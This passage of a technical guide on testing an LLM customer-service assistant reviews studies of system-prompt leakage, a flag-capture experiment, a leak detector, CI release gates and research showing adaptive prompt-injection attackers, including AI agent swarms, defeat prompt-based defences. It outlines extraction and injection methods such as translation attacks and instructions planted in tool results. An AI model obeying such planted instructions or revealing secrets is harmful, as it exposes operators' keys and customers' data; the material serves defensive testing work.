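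Every leaked prompt revealed how the application worked, but most exposed no secrets. Workflow information, such as tool names and parameters, appeared in 5.1%, content from private documents in 4.7%, and developers' personal details in 2.9%. Only 1.6%, or about 17 applications, exposed access secrets such as passwords for other services. One was a popular travel planner whose developer had put an API key for the mapping service Amap in the prompt. Anyone who extracted the key could have used the service at the developer's expense.

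*A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) gives an earlier and larger-sounding figure for custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users build by adding their own instructions, files and tools. The abstract describes an analysis of 14,904 custom GPTs and reports that 92.20% leaked their system prompts, while the main text gives 92.90%. Serpa and colleagues repeat the 92.20% figure as a result for all 14,904.

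The results by category imply a much smaller test. The numbers of leaking GPTs add up to 4,318, and the percentages imply that the researchers tested about 4,648, which gives the 92.90% leak rate. Most of the gap arises because the researchers considered only 200 GPTs in each of the two catch-all categories, "Other" and "None". The sample is still large, but those categories make up a far smaller share of it than of the store.

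The evidence for each leak is also weaker than in Yang and colleagues' study. Ogundoyin and colleagues used one fixed prompt for each type of attack and scored the replies as 1 or 0, and their methods section describes no check for invented prompts. They made a similar mistake in trying to explain why 21 GPTs had resisted every attack. They asked the GPTs which OpenAI model they ran on and concluded from the replies that the model alone did not determine resistance. That may be true, but a model can invent its answer as easily as it can invent a system prompt.

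Nevan ruled out invented leaks by using a random string. Serpa and colleagues gave 363 models from the OpenRouter catalogue the same short system prompt. It contained a secret 16-character flag and told the model never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, tried to obtain the flag from each model and succeeded with 296 of them (82%). Another 17 were unreachable or unsuitable for the test, so the rate among the usable models was 86%.

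The 50 models that kept the flag include most of the newest ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. In the last phase, the agent captured only one more flag in roughly 2,700 conversations. Newer models were not consistently better, though. GPT-5 kept the flag, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 leaked it, and GPT-5.5 kept it. Each of these is a single result, so the differences could be luck, but the shop should still repeat its leak tests whenever it changes models.

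A capture in this experiment proves only that the model revealed the flag at least once. Because the agent moved on after its first success, the study doesn't measure how often the attack works. It also doesn't provide a fair ranking of the techniques. French accounts for 119 of the captures partly because the agent tried it first, which left only the more resistant models for other languages. The flag had no meaning, and Serpa and colleagues note that a model might guard a credit card number more carefully.

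The studies' percentages are similar but measure different things. Yang and colleagues tested finished applications, and about half of those that leaked had tried to protect their prompts. Nevan gave bare models a strict ban on disclosure and tested them against a persistent attacker. Both results suggest that the shop shouldn't rely on an instruction to keep its discount code secret.

### Detecting the questions that lead to leaks

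Instead of examining the replies, a team can look for suspicious questions. Nayan and colleagues built a detector called AdvGuard, which checks each message before the model receives it:

1. A small classifier estimates whether the message is an obvious attempt at extraction, and AdvGuard blocks it if the risk is high.
2. If the message passes, AdvGuard compares its meaning with earlier messages in the session and links it to the most similar one, provided they are similar enough.
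3. When a group of linked messages becomes unusually similar, a second classifier examines the pattern of links and decides whether it looks like an attack or like ordinary follow-up questions.

The last two steps target attackers who spread their attempt over several harmless-looking messages. In tests that mixed attacks with ordinary messages, AdvGuard caught between 91% and 100% of the attacks and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless traffic. Checks averaged about 33 milliseconds.

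As with the shop's judge, most of the detector's flags can be wrong when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 honest messages and 10 extraction attempts a day. At the highest measured error rate, AdvGuard would block 340 honest messages and at most 10 real attacks.

Nayan and colleagues also tested AdvGuard against two automated attackers that adapted to its responses. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage was at most 0.01 when measured by exact match but reached 0.09 when measured by matching parts of the prompt. A team that reported only exact matches would miss most of the remaining leakage.

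AdvGuard has no access to the replies or the system prompt, so its warnings are not evidence of a leak. It also doesn't cover attacks spread over several accounts or hidden in documents. The shop could use a detector like this to protect customers' conversations, but its tests would still need to check the replies.

### Whether a leaked prompt is a vulnerability in itself

Some organisations treat the disclosure of a system prompt as a security fault, whatever the prompt contains. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2741* (2026), an entry in a public database of open-source software flaws, describes how ordinary users of Open WebUI, a web interface for language models, could read the system prompts that administrators had set. The entry rates the flaw 6.5 out of 10 (medium), with a high impact on confidentiality. Alibaba and Baidu also gave medium ratings to the leaks that Yang and colleagues reported, and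 paid rewards for them.

In the Open WebUI leak, the application sent the prompts to the user's browser in an ordinary web response, without involving the model. A test that only attacks the assistant through chat would not have found the leak.

The Open WebUI entry cites OWASP's 2025 guidance on system prompt leakage, but that guidance supports the opposite view. OWASP wrote that the real risk comes from what the prompt contains, or from an application that relies on the model to enforce permissions, rather than from disclosure of the prompt itself.

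OWASP's current edition, with its broader category of hidden context exposure, keeps much of this position. According to the security company SecureFlag's summary of the new entry, exposure matters for security when the hidden text reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that materially help an attacker. SecureFlag advises developers to assume that outsiders can discover this text. The list of sensitive content now covers most system prompts of any complexity, so the two sides may disagree less in practice than they seem to.

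OpenAI objects to treating leaks as ordinary vulnerabilities for a different reason. Its policy, which Yang and colleagues quote, is that model safety issues "do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because developers can't fix each one directly. This is a reason not to pay a reward for each leak, but leaks may still be harmful.

The strongest reason to treat a prompt's wording as sensitive is commercial. A custom GPT's developer may have little to sell except its instructions, and a competitor who extracts them can copy the product. Leaked instructions can also help an attacker carry out a second attack. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI code editor, where an attacker who knew the prompt could misuse a poorly protected tool to steal configuration files.

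The wording of the shop's system prompt has little value, but the discount code is worth money. The shop's developer should therefore treat a leak of the code as a vulnerability and a leak of the refund rule as harmless. She should also give the system prompt to the model that attacks the refund rule, because the rule is too weak if it holds only against attackers who haven't read it.

### What a finding has to record

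Suppose the developer runs the translation attack against the prompt with the new line about brief answers, and the assistant reveals the code. From a screenshot alone, a colleague couldn't tell which prompt or model produced the leak, or how often the attack works. A reproducible finding needs the following fields.

| Field | Entry for the shop's discount code |
|---|---|
| Forbidden outcome | A customer receives the discount code, whole or in part |
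| Prompt version and hash | Version 41, with the new line; SHA-256 hash beginning 9b27 |
| Model identifier | The provider's name and the dated model name |
| Settings | Temperature 0.7; answers of up to 1,000 tokens; no fixed seed; runtime filter off |
| Secret | A random test string in place of the real code |
| Conversations and tool calls | 50 complete conversations with one customer message each; no tool calls |
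| Judge | String search, version 3, which ignores case and spaces and decodes Base64 |
| Date | October 5, 2026, 14:10 to 14:32 UTC |
| Successes out of attempts | 14 of 50 (28%); no technical errors |
| Control | 50 attempts with a different test string; the first string never appeared |

A hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a text. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters, and changing a single comma in the prompt changes the hash completely. The developer should calculate it from the complete instructions, including the tool descriptions, because a version number for the prompt file alone won't reflect a change elsewhere.

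The record should include every conversation, even the 36 failed attempts. Without them, nobody can check the 28% or find leaks that the judge missed. The record should also separate technical errors from refusals. If ten of the 36 had failed because the provider's server didn't answer, the correct result would be 14 out of 40, or 35%.

The attack succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts, which gives a 95% Wilson interval of 17% to 42% for the true success rate. The leak is common even at the low end of that range. To find out whether the new line caused it, the developer runs the same attack on the old prompt, where it succeeds in 12 of 50 attempts. Chance could easily explain a difference this small. She has found a serious fault but no evidence of a security regression, and rejecting the new line would leave the fault in place.

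Nevan's records are mostly a good example to follow. The software stored every request and reply in a database with the time in UTC, logged technical errors separately, and saved checksums (hashes of whole files) with its lists of captured and remaining models. The checksums reveal accidental damage, but not tampering by someone who also updates the checksum. The main gap is that the researchers did not repeat each attack to measure its success rate.

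### Replaying a transcript and repeating an attack

A colleague can check the finding by replaying the stored transcript, which means running the judge again on the saved replies without calling the model. The judge's string search should find the same 14 leaks every time. If the shop later improves the judge, a replay also shows whether the new version finds leaks that the old one missed.

A replay shows what the assistant did on October 5, but not whether it still leaks. The saved replies never change, so a team that put only a replay in its test suite would get the same result before and after the repair.

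To learn how the current system behaves, a tester has to run the attack again in new conversations and collect new replies. Results will vary between runs. If the true success rate is 28%, five attempts will all fail 19% of the time (0.72⁵), and ten will all fail about 4% of the time, so she shouldn't dismiss the finding as impossible to reproduce after a handful of refusals.

If the provider has withdrawn the model, testers may no longer be able to reproduce a prompt leak live. The stored conversations are then the only evidence, which is another reason to save them in full. Even if the model's name is still available, it may point to a different version.

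### Moving the code out of the prompt

Adding a stronger warning to the prompt, the easiest response, may not prevent a leak. Nevan's system prompt already had a warning that explicitly named translation, and the translation attack still worked on 116 models. The shop could also block replies that contain the exact code, but that filter would miss an encoded copy.

The assistant doesn't need the code. Only staff give it out, so the developer can delete it from the prompt and keep it in the system that staff use for complaints. For a serious complaint, the assistant can call a tool that queues the case for a person. The tool must not return the code to the assistant, because tool results also become part of the model's input, which the model can reveal.

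The shop also has to cancel the old code and issue a new one, because customers may already have extracted the old one and version control keeps the earlier prompt that contains it. The developer can search past conversations for the old code to see whether it reached anyone, although the search may miss disguised copies.

After the repair, the original attack makes a poor regression test. The assistant can't reveal a code that it never receives, so the test would pass however badly the prompt leaked. The developer can replace it with three checks:

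1. A static check builds the complete request and searches it for any active discount code. It should fail on version 41, with the test string registered as an active code, and pass on the repaired version. If it passes on both, the check itself is broken.
2. A live test puts a random code in a staff note on a test order and asks about that order. It checks whether the assistant can obtain a code from the shop's data and pass it on.
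3. A second live test repeats the translation attack against a canary in the prompt. It measures whether the assistant still reveals its instructions, which matters if somebody later adds another secret.

The live tests cover text that reaches the model only at runtime, and the developer has to repeat them enough times to allow for chance.

### Keeping secrets out of the evidence

A complete record of a leak can cause another leak, because it contains the system prompt, the secret and a working attack, and CI servers often keep test output where every developer can read it. If a second model judges the replies, the shop also sends the secret to that model's provider.

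Using a random test string instead of the real code removes most of this danger, because the string is worthless outside the test. This doesn't help when the leak comes from a real customer's conversation. In that case, the developer should make a redacted copy that replaces the secret with a description, such as "discount code, complete", and removes the customer's personal details. She should store the original separately and delete it once the shop no longer needs it as evidence.

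A program that redacts only exact copies of the code misses encoded copies, just as exact search does, so the developer should also run the judge's decoding steps on the redacted record.

A hash can also reveal a short secret. Suppose the redacted record shows the whole prompt except for the code, along with the hash of the original prompt. Anyone who can read the record can insert possible codes and hash each result until one matches. If the code is a common word followed by two digits, there may be only about a million possibilities, which an ordinary computer can try within seconds. A random 16-character test string has far too many possibilities to try this way.

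Access to the original needs a technical restriction. In Nevan, the software replaced the flag with a placeholder before the attacking agent saw any reply, so the agent learned only whether it had succeeded. But the flag and the full database were in a folder protected only by a written instruction not to open it. The researchers reviewed the transcripts and found no violation in any capture. The shop should instead use file permissions and give its attacking agent an account that can't read the folder containing the original.

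## The release gate: which tests run when, and what blocks a change

The team needs a release gate, a rule that turns test results into a decision to release, hold or reject a change. Without one, the shop could still release a faulty prompt despite good evidence of the fault. The gate also has to fit into a working day, because few developers will wait six hours to learn whether one added sentence is safe.

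The shop's developer has moved the discount code out of the prompt and now wants to release the line "Answer briefly and resolve the issue as fast as possible." She has rated it high risk because it could affect refunds.

### One edit from the editor to the release

The shop can test the edit at five points. The numbers below suit this example and are not a standard.

| Stage | What runs | How many times | Time limit | Who sees the result |
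|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editor | Static checks and ten stored refund attacks | Once, on the new prompt | 1 minute | The developer |
| Pull request | Static checks, functional tests and 245 refund attacks | Attacks once on the old prompt and once on the new | 15 minutes | The developer and the reviewer |
| Merge | Static checks and a few attacks from every category | Once, on the merged prompt | 10 minutes | Everyone who works on the assistant |
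| Nightly run | All 20 categories of attack, and a search for new attacks | About 716 runs per category and version | 4 hours | The person responsible for security |
| Release candidate | The frozen suite and long conversations, against the whole application | Ten times with the runtime filter on and ten with it off | One working day | The person who approves the release |

The ten attacks in the editor catch gross mistakes, such as a deleted refund rule, before the developer takes up a colleague's time, but passing them doesn't show that the prompt is safe.

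The main comparison runs at the pull request, where 245 paired attacks are enough to detect a rise from 2% to 6%. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) tested a marketing assistant one question at a time and found that each extra question added about six seconds. At that speed, the 490 runs (245 attacks on each version of the prompt) would take about 49 minutes, or about five if the shop runs ten at once. Promptfoo's *Testing Prompts with GitHub Actions* describes a ready-made version of this step. When a pull request edits a prompt file, the tool compares the answers before and after the edit and posts a link to the results on the pull request.

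The run after the merge tests edits together for the first time. While the developer was working on her line, a colleague may have added an instruction to offer unhappy customers something extra, and each edit passed on its own. Maiorano's gate ran after every merge into the main branch. A gate this late can still prevent a bad release, but the bad change is already in the shared version, and colleagues build on it until someone removes it.

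The nightly run has time for every test. At six seconds each, 716 runs in each of 20 categories on two prompt versions would take about 48 hours in sequence, or 2.4 hours with 20 at once. Bhardwaj adapts the number of repeats to how much an agent's behaviour varies, and reports that stable agents need only a quarter to a seventh as many. The nightly run should also catch silent model updates. For this, the team has to compare each night's results with earlier results for the same prompt, because an update that weakens both versions equally leaves the difference between them unchanged.

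A release candidate is the exact combination of prompt, model, tools and code that the team intends to release. If the hash of the released combination differs from that of the tested one, the test results are for a different product. This can happen without an edit when prompts are stored outside version control. In MLflow, a tool for managing models and prompts, an application can load whichever prompt is labeled "production", and Databricks' *Prompt caching* notes that such labels can point to different versions over time. Moving the label therefore has to go through the gate too.

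Zhou proposes a similar sequence for regulated software, with component tests on every code change, batch evaluations used to decide promotion to production, and scenario tests before release. Promptfoo's sample configurations run only ordinary evaluations on pull requests and run the red-team scan daily. A daily scan is too late for a prompt line that could affect refunds, because the change may be live before the scan starts.

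### Choosing tests by what the edit touched

Running every attack on every pull request would be slow and possibly expensive. Promptfoo estimates that one red-team run costs from a few cents to hundreds of dollars. The developer can instead label each stored attack with the part of the application it targets, and run only the attacks that target the parts being changed.

| What the edit touches | Attacks on the pull request |
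|---|---|
| Permissions | Every attack on the changed rule |
| Secrets | Leak attacks against a canary, and a static check of the complete request |
| Tools | Planted documents and attempts to misuse the tool |
| Tone | Ten attacks from each of the 20 categories |
| Choice of model | All categories at full size |

Promptfoo's *Command line* documents a filter that runs only the tests whose labels match a given value. Using it to choose tests for each edit depends on developers labeling their edits correctly. A hurried developer might label "Answer briefly and resolve the issue as fast as possible" as a tone change and skip most of the refund attacks, so a small core suite should run on every edit, whatever its label.

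Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, let the application's behaviour guide the choice. They argue that one failed case doesn't establish a regression, while an overall score doesn't reveal which behaviour got worse, so they work with groups of similar tests:

1. Their software runs all the tests on the old version and forms groups in which the tests resemble each other and either mostly pass or mostly fail.
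2. After a change, it runs a few tests from each group on the new version.
3. It reads the logs of those runs and estimates how much more likely each group has become to fail.
4. It ranks the groups by this estimate, and the team runs the highest-ranked ones in full until the time or money runs out.

On software-repair tasks, this order found the regressed groups sooner than a random order did, for every dataset and budget in the study. Random order is a weak baseline, since a developer who reads the edit would probably beat it too. The method also relies on signals specific to code repair, such as whether the agent edited the same files as the known fix. The shop would have to find its own signals, and it would have little data to find them in, because nearly all its stored attacks fail against the old version.

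### Settings for triggers, caches and failed builds

The trigger determines which changes get tested. In Promptfoo's *CI/CD Integration for LLM Evaluation and Security*, the sample evaluation starts when a pull request changes a file in the prompts folder or Promptfoo's configuration file. If the shop copied this, a new description of the order lookup would reach customers untested, because it is in the application's code. The shop can add more folders to the trigger, but it would be safer to build the complete model request on every pull request, compare it with the released one, and start the attacks if anything differs.

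Caching can undo much of the statistics. A cache stores the model's answers so that a repeated request costs nothing. According to Promptfoo's *Caching*, the tool keeps successful answers for 14 days by default. This causes three problems for a red-team test:

- The new prompt gets fresh answers, while the old one may get answers from last week, so a change in the service looks like an effect of the edit.
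- A developer who reruns a suspicious result gets the same answers again and may take them for confirmation. Promptfoo stores each repeat separately, so even a run with ten repeats can come entirely from the cache.
- The nightly run can miss a silent model update for up to two weeks.

Turning the cache off in the tool's settings fixes this. Promptfoo's command-line documentation lists the cache as off by default, but its caching page lists it as on, so the shop should set it explicitly. The evaluation tool from TensorZero, which makes software for running LLM applications, caches by default but has an "off" mode.

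A CI server reads a test's result from the exit code, the number a program returns when it ends. Promptfoo returns exit code 100 if the share of passed tests is below the team's threshold, which is 100% by default. This default is unusable for the refund attacks. If the true attack success rate is 2%, even the current prompt has less than a 1% chance of withstanding all 245 attacks. The shop therefore has to save the results and apply its own rule.

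That rule must count missing results. Promptfoo's sample script for a 95% pass-rate threshold divides successes by successes plus failures, which leaves out technical errors because the tool counts them separately. Promptfoo also has a time limit, after which it marks all remaining tests as errors. If the run stops after 50 of the 245 attacks and the application resisted all 50, the script reports a pass rate of 100%.

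Langfuse (2026), which makes software for monitoring and evaluating LLM applications, added its own CI gate in May. Its guide, *Experiments in CI/CD*, requires the gate to fail if there are missing cases, duplicate cases or invalid verdicts. By default, the build also fails after a regression or a crashed script.

### Three rules for blocking a change

A gate can limit the attack success rate itself, limit its rise over the released version, or block certain outcomes however rare they are.

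| Rule | In the shop | What it lets through | What it wrongly blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute limit | At most 5% of attacks get a late refund | A rise from 1% to 4% | A repair that lowers the rate from 9% to 6% |
| Limit on the rise | At most 4 points above the released version | A serious fault that both versions share | A riskier feature that the shop has decided to accept |
| Blocked outcome | No customer ever sees another customer's order | Anything that isn't on the list | Every edit, as long as the released version has the same fault |

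A limit on how much each edit can raise the rate also allows a gradual increase. With a limit of four points, five edits that each add two points would all pass, and the rate would go from 2% to 12%. The shop should compare each candidate with a baseline that a person has approved, as well as with the latest version. Langfuse recommends keeping this baseline as a reviewed file in the repository and never generating it from the version under test.

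Langfuse also describes a stricter rule: every case that passed in the approved baseline must still pass. The argument for it is that fixing two cases and breaking one improves the average, even if the broken case is the one that matters. The rule works well when a correct answer is nearly certain, as in a functional test about the length of the refund period. It doesn't work for attacks that succeed occasionally. If each of 200 attacks has a 2% chance of success against both versions, there is about a 98% chance that at least one attack that failed before will succeed now, even if nothing has changed.

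Blocking a release on specific outcomes also prevents a weighted score from hiding a serious failure. *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026) combines task success, policy compliance, cost, speed and other measures into one score. In one weighting, policy counts for 15%, so an application that broke every policy but was otherwise perfect would score 0.85 out of 1. Maiorano therefore makes policy compliance a separate condition, and a run that violates policy can't pass, whatever its score.

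One confirmed case is enough to trigger such a rule, but a run without one is only weak evidence of safety. If an attack reveals another customer's order once in 200 tries, a run of 245 tries will miss it 29% of the time. The judge must also have a very low false-flag rate. If it wrongly flags 3% of failed attacks, a run of 245 would produce about seven false flags and block nearly every edit. The shop should use a tool-call check or a string search for this rule, or have a person confirm each flag.

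The shop can combine the rules like this:

1. Reject the edit if a person confirms a blocked outcome.
2. Reject it if the late-refund rate is clearly above 5%, or at least four points above the released version's with chance ruled out.
3. Release it if every test finished, the rate is clearly below 5% and there is no sign of a rise.
4. Hold it in all other cases.

"Clearly" means the whole 95% interval lies on one side of the limit. Ten successes in 200 attacks give a measured rate of 5% and an interval from 2.7% to 9.0%, so the developer would have to hold the edit and collect more evidence.

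### Holds and waivers

A hold needs an owner, a deadline and a next step, such as running another 200 attacks or having a person read the flagged answers. If the deadline passes, the edit should stay unreleased, because otherwise a team under pressure could release a held edit just by waiting for the deadline.

The team should also decide in advance how many extra runs to do, and analyse all of them together. If a single run catches a certain regression 80% of the time, and the developer may try three times and keep the best result, the regression gets through 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³). Developers used to flaky tests in ordinary software will press "run again" without thinking of it as cheating.

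A waiver is written permission to release a change despite a failed test. The shop needs waivers because of problems like the translation attack in the previous section, which extracted the discount code in about a quarter of attempts, with or without the new line. With that leak on the list of blocked outcomes, the gate would have stopped every edit, including an urgent correction to the delivery policy, although none of them made the leak worse. A waiver would let the correction through while the developer moved the code out of the prompt.

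The waiver should name the failed test, the prompt version, the measured rate, the reason, the person who granted it and an expiry date. It should cover only that fault at about that rate, so that a leak in 40 of 50 attempts would block the change again. Langfuse applies the same principle to baselines, where known failures may stay only after someone has reviewed and accepted them.

Whoever edits a prompt shouldn't approve the waiver for that edit. Zhou recommends separating the people who design and run the tests from those who review them, a practice borrowed from risk management in finance. In the shop, the head of customer service could accept a higher risk of late refunds, because refunds come out of the customer service budget. Decisions about risks to customers' data should go to whoever is responsible for data protection. In a company of three people, the separation may only mean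 that a colleague reads the waiver before it takes effect, but that is still better than no separation.

### What happened at one gate in 38 runs

Published records of a working gate are rare. Maiorano's is the most detailed, covering more than 20 internal releases of a marketing analytics assistant over four weeks. The assistant consisted of eight cooperating agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no outside customers yet. The gate applied five measures.

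| Measure | Target | Reject below | Result in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task success: the assistant did what the user asked | At least 80% | 56% | 91.5% to 100% |
| Context: it kept track of a longer research conversation | At least 90% | 63% | 100% every time |
| Response time that 95% of answers met | Under 15 seconds | – | 8.0 to 14.6 seconds |
| Safety: it withstood injections and harmful requests | At least 95% | 66.5% | 96% to 100% |
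| Evidence: it cited a source where it needed one | At least 80% | 56% | 50% to 100% |

The gate released a build if it met all five targets, and rejected it if any measure fell below 70% of its target. Anything in between led to a hold, and the team had to decide. (The response time needs a rule of its own, because lower is better. Maiorano's sample code overlooks this and, taken literally, would reject an assistant that answers in under 10.5 seconds.)

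Of the 38 runs, 36 ended in a release and two in a rejection. None ended in a hold, so the study contains no evidence on how well people handle borderline cases. The rejections were the first two runs, in which the assistant cited sources in only half of the answers that needed them. From the third run on, evidence coverage never fell below 86%. The gate therefore never caught a bad edit to a version it had already approved, though catching such edits is the shop's main reason for having a gate.

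Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with some of the measures removed. Both rejected builds would have passed without the evidence measure, while removing the safety measure changed no decisions. Maiorano concludes that evidence coverage is the best detector of severe regressions and that the full gate missed none. But this calculation defines the severe regressions as the two builds that the full gate rejected, so the gate could not have missed any.

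The safety score changed only when the number of questions changed. Every run with 59 questions scored 97%, every run with 88 scored 98%, and every run with 106 scored 96%, despite weeks of changes to the assistant. Either those changes had no effect on safety, or the measure was too coarse to show the effect.

A 95% target also allows one failure in 20, and 34 of the 36 released builds had failed at least one safety test. One failure in 20 may be acceptable for rude answers, but in the shop that failure could be an assistant reading out other customers' orders. Maiorano suggests at least 99% for healthcare, but any percentage counts all failures equally, so the worst ones belong on a list of blocked outcomes. The threshold for rejection is even looser. An assistant that failed a third of its safety tests would only have been held, not rejected.

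In a more direct test from *LLM Readiness Harness*, Maiorano removed the main safety rules from the prompt of a program that routes support tickets, then ran 60 tickets from each of two datasets. The share of answers that complied with policy fell by 97 percentage points on one dataset and 93 on the other, and the gate rejected the prompt both times. This confirms that the gate works, but anyone who read five answers would notice a drop that large. A single line about brief answers would probably have a much smaller effect.

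The accuracy of the gate's verdicts on single answers is also uncertain. Maiorano gave 60 answers to two people and a stronger Gemini model, without revealing the gate's verdicts. The model's verdicts matched the gate's on 63% of the answers, and it rejected nine of the 40 that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented features. One of the two people agreed with the gate no more often than chance. Maiorano attributes much of the disagreement to answers that the gate failed for being slow but whose text looks fine. This explains most of the gate's extra rejections, but not the nine faulty answers it passed.

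The timing results are the most useful to other teams. The median run took about 407 seconds and the longest took about 13 minutes, short enough to run the tests after every merge. However, the study covers only one system, and its only author also developed the method.

### Protecting the pipeline that runs the attacks

A red-team job in CI holds a key for the model provider and often a token that lets it act on the repository. It also sends the application messages written to make it misbehave. If the application has real tools, a successful test attack can do real damage.

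AI agents that review code or sort bug reports in CI are in a similar position. *GitInject* (2026) points out that they can hold a repository token, post comments and run commands while they process text from strangers. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026), a study of 1,033 AI-assisted actions (reusable steps for CI jobs), distinguishes two dangers. An outsider's text can reach the agent's prompt directly, or it can influence the agent's output, which a later script uses. The shop's test job faces the second danger, because other programs read the result files containing the assistant's answers to hostile messages.

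Attackers already target CI. The software company Elastic, which published its account to introduce its own detection tool, says attackers shifted in 2025 and 2026 from production servers to the automation that deploys to them. Typically, they steal a developer's credentials, alter a CI job and collect the secrets it can read. In February 2026, an automated campaign searched public repositories for jobs that ran outsiders' code with access to secrets, and also tried prompt injection against AI code reviewers. In the worst case, the attackers took over a security scanner's repository, and a follow-on attack exposed 33,000 secrets on nearly 7,000 machines.

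The shop can't keep hostile text out of its red-team tests, so it has to limit what a successful attack could reach.

| What the job has | What could go wrong | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| A key for the model provider | A thief uses the model at the shop's expense | A separate test key with a spending limit |
| A repository token | An attack changes the code or the tests | Read-only access for the job that runs the attacks |
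| A network connection | The application sends data to an attacker | Connections to the model provider only |
| Order records | An attack reveals a real customer's address | Invented customers and orders |
| Pull requests from outsiders | Their code reads the shop's keys | No keys until a colleague has read the code |

Promptfoo recommends several of these measures, including keys with minimal rights, private machines for sensitive data and restricted outbound connections. Its sample workflows, however, install the newest version of the tool on every run, which would give a compromised release immediate access to the shop's keys. They also create a shareable link to the results, which can contain the system prompt and working attacks. The shop should pin the tool to a specific version and leave out the link.

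Comments on pull requests need the same care because Langfuse's action can post a table of the application's answers in them. If the shop also uses an AI code reviewer that reads comments, an answer that repeats an attack exposes the reviewer to that attack. A separate job with permission to comment should post only the counts and a reference to the restricted record.

Anyone who can edit the gate's limits, waiver list or approved baseline in the same pull request as a prompt change can make the gate pass that change. The CI server should therefore read these files from the protected main branch, and changes to them should need a second person's approval.

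Stolen keys are less useful if they expire quickly. Elastic blames the follow-on attack through the security scanner on tokens that still worked weeks after the theft. A test key that the shop issues for one run and then cancels would no longer have worked by then.

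## What a passed test suite establishes

Suppose the shop's new line gets through the gate. Five of the 245 refund attacks succeed against each version of the prompt, which puts the attack success rate clearly below the 5% limit, and no test produces a blocked outcome. The developer writes on the pull request that the change is safe to release. Her conclusion depends on an argument that she probably hasn't written down:

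1. The suite represents the attacks that matter.
2. The tested configuration matches the deployed one.
3. The judge is accurate.
4. The team ran enough tests.
5. Therefore, the change is safe to release.

She can check the judge against human-labelled answers and calculate how many runs she needs. The other two premises are harder to support.

The conclusion also needs an unlisted premise, that the shop can tolerate the attacks that still succeed. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, a customer who makes 50 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one late refund. The shop may accept that risk if a person checks refunds before paying them, but it could hardly accept the same risk of disclosing another customer's address.

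### Attackers who adapt

Stored attacks don't reproduce what an attacker can do after failing, which is try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined how much this matters for 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The original evaluations of most of these defences reported attack success rates near zero, but they typically used fixed lists of attacks or weak automated searches not adapted to the defence.

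Nasr and colleagues used attackers that learned from each result and revised their next attempt. Some were programs, and others were people in an online competition with more than 500 entrants. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Three of the defences work only by changing the prompt, so they are closest to the shop's situation. Two of these are Spotlighting, which uses special markers to set trusted text apart, and Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after any untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as rarely as 1% of the time, while the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time.

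The shop is unlikely to see the same rates, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and let some of them see a filter's confidence score, which no customer could see. An attacker who can revise an attempt many times also has more chances than a fixed attack. Even so, the results weaken the case for calling an application secure because known attacks fail. Nasr and colleagues report that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks were often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

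Later work found a smaller gap in the same direction. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On a small Llama model, the gap was 11.5 percentage points.

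In the newest study, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used much stronger models. They note that attacks people wrote for an earlier competition succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then built a better attacker, in which eight pairs of AI agents look for an instruction to plant in a tool's result. The agents share notes and can see each other's best attempts. In each of 100 scenarios, the agents try to make the model call a harmless tool unrelated to the user's request, such as one that records blood pressure when the user asked to book a tutoring session.

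With up to 320 queries per scenario, the attacker failed in 66 of the 100 scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon, the most resistant of the seven models. Four of the other models resisted in only one scenario each. The attacker's ability made a large difference. When the weaker Gemini 3.8 Flash attacked with 150 queries per scenario, Argon resisted every time (a second table gives 99.1%). When Argon was the attacker, it broke its own defences in 13 scenarios. The shop's assistant can therefore become less secure even if nobody changes it, because attackers gain access to better models.

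The 66% figure probably understates how well a finished product would resist. Kurakin and colleagues switched off Google's defences outside the model, and they tested a harmless goal, which a model may resist less than theft. In a separate test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those defences on, another version of the attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. The researchers work for Google DeepMind, so their ranking of Gemini above three competing models needs an independent check.

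### Tuning the prompt to the tests

A suite becomes less representative as the team uses it. Suppose the developer stops the stored phone-approval attack by adding "Ignore claims that staff approved a refund by phone" to the prompt. A customer who claims that staff approved it by email may still succeed. The test score has improved more than the assistant's security, a problem known in machine learning as overfitting.

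An automatic prompt optimiser can overfit faster because it tries many wordings and keeps those with the best scores. RPO, the remaining prompt-based defence that Nasr and colleagues broke, searches this way for a defensive prompt that makes a collection of attacks fail. Two kinds of new attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. Training the model itself on known attacks didn't solve the problem. Against MetaSecAlign, a model trained this way, a benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time. *Learning to Inject* (2026) suggests this happens because attacks written by a model trained to attack are unlike any that a defence trained on a fixed set has seen.

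To detect overfitting, the team can hide some attacks from whoever edits the prompt and use them only for a final check. Suppose the shop has 20 kinds of manipulation, each in ten wordings. If it hides 40 of the 200 attacks at random, the editor will almost certainly still see every kind, and the hidden attacks will test little more than new phrasing. Hiding all ten wordings of four kinds is a harder and more useful test.

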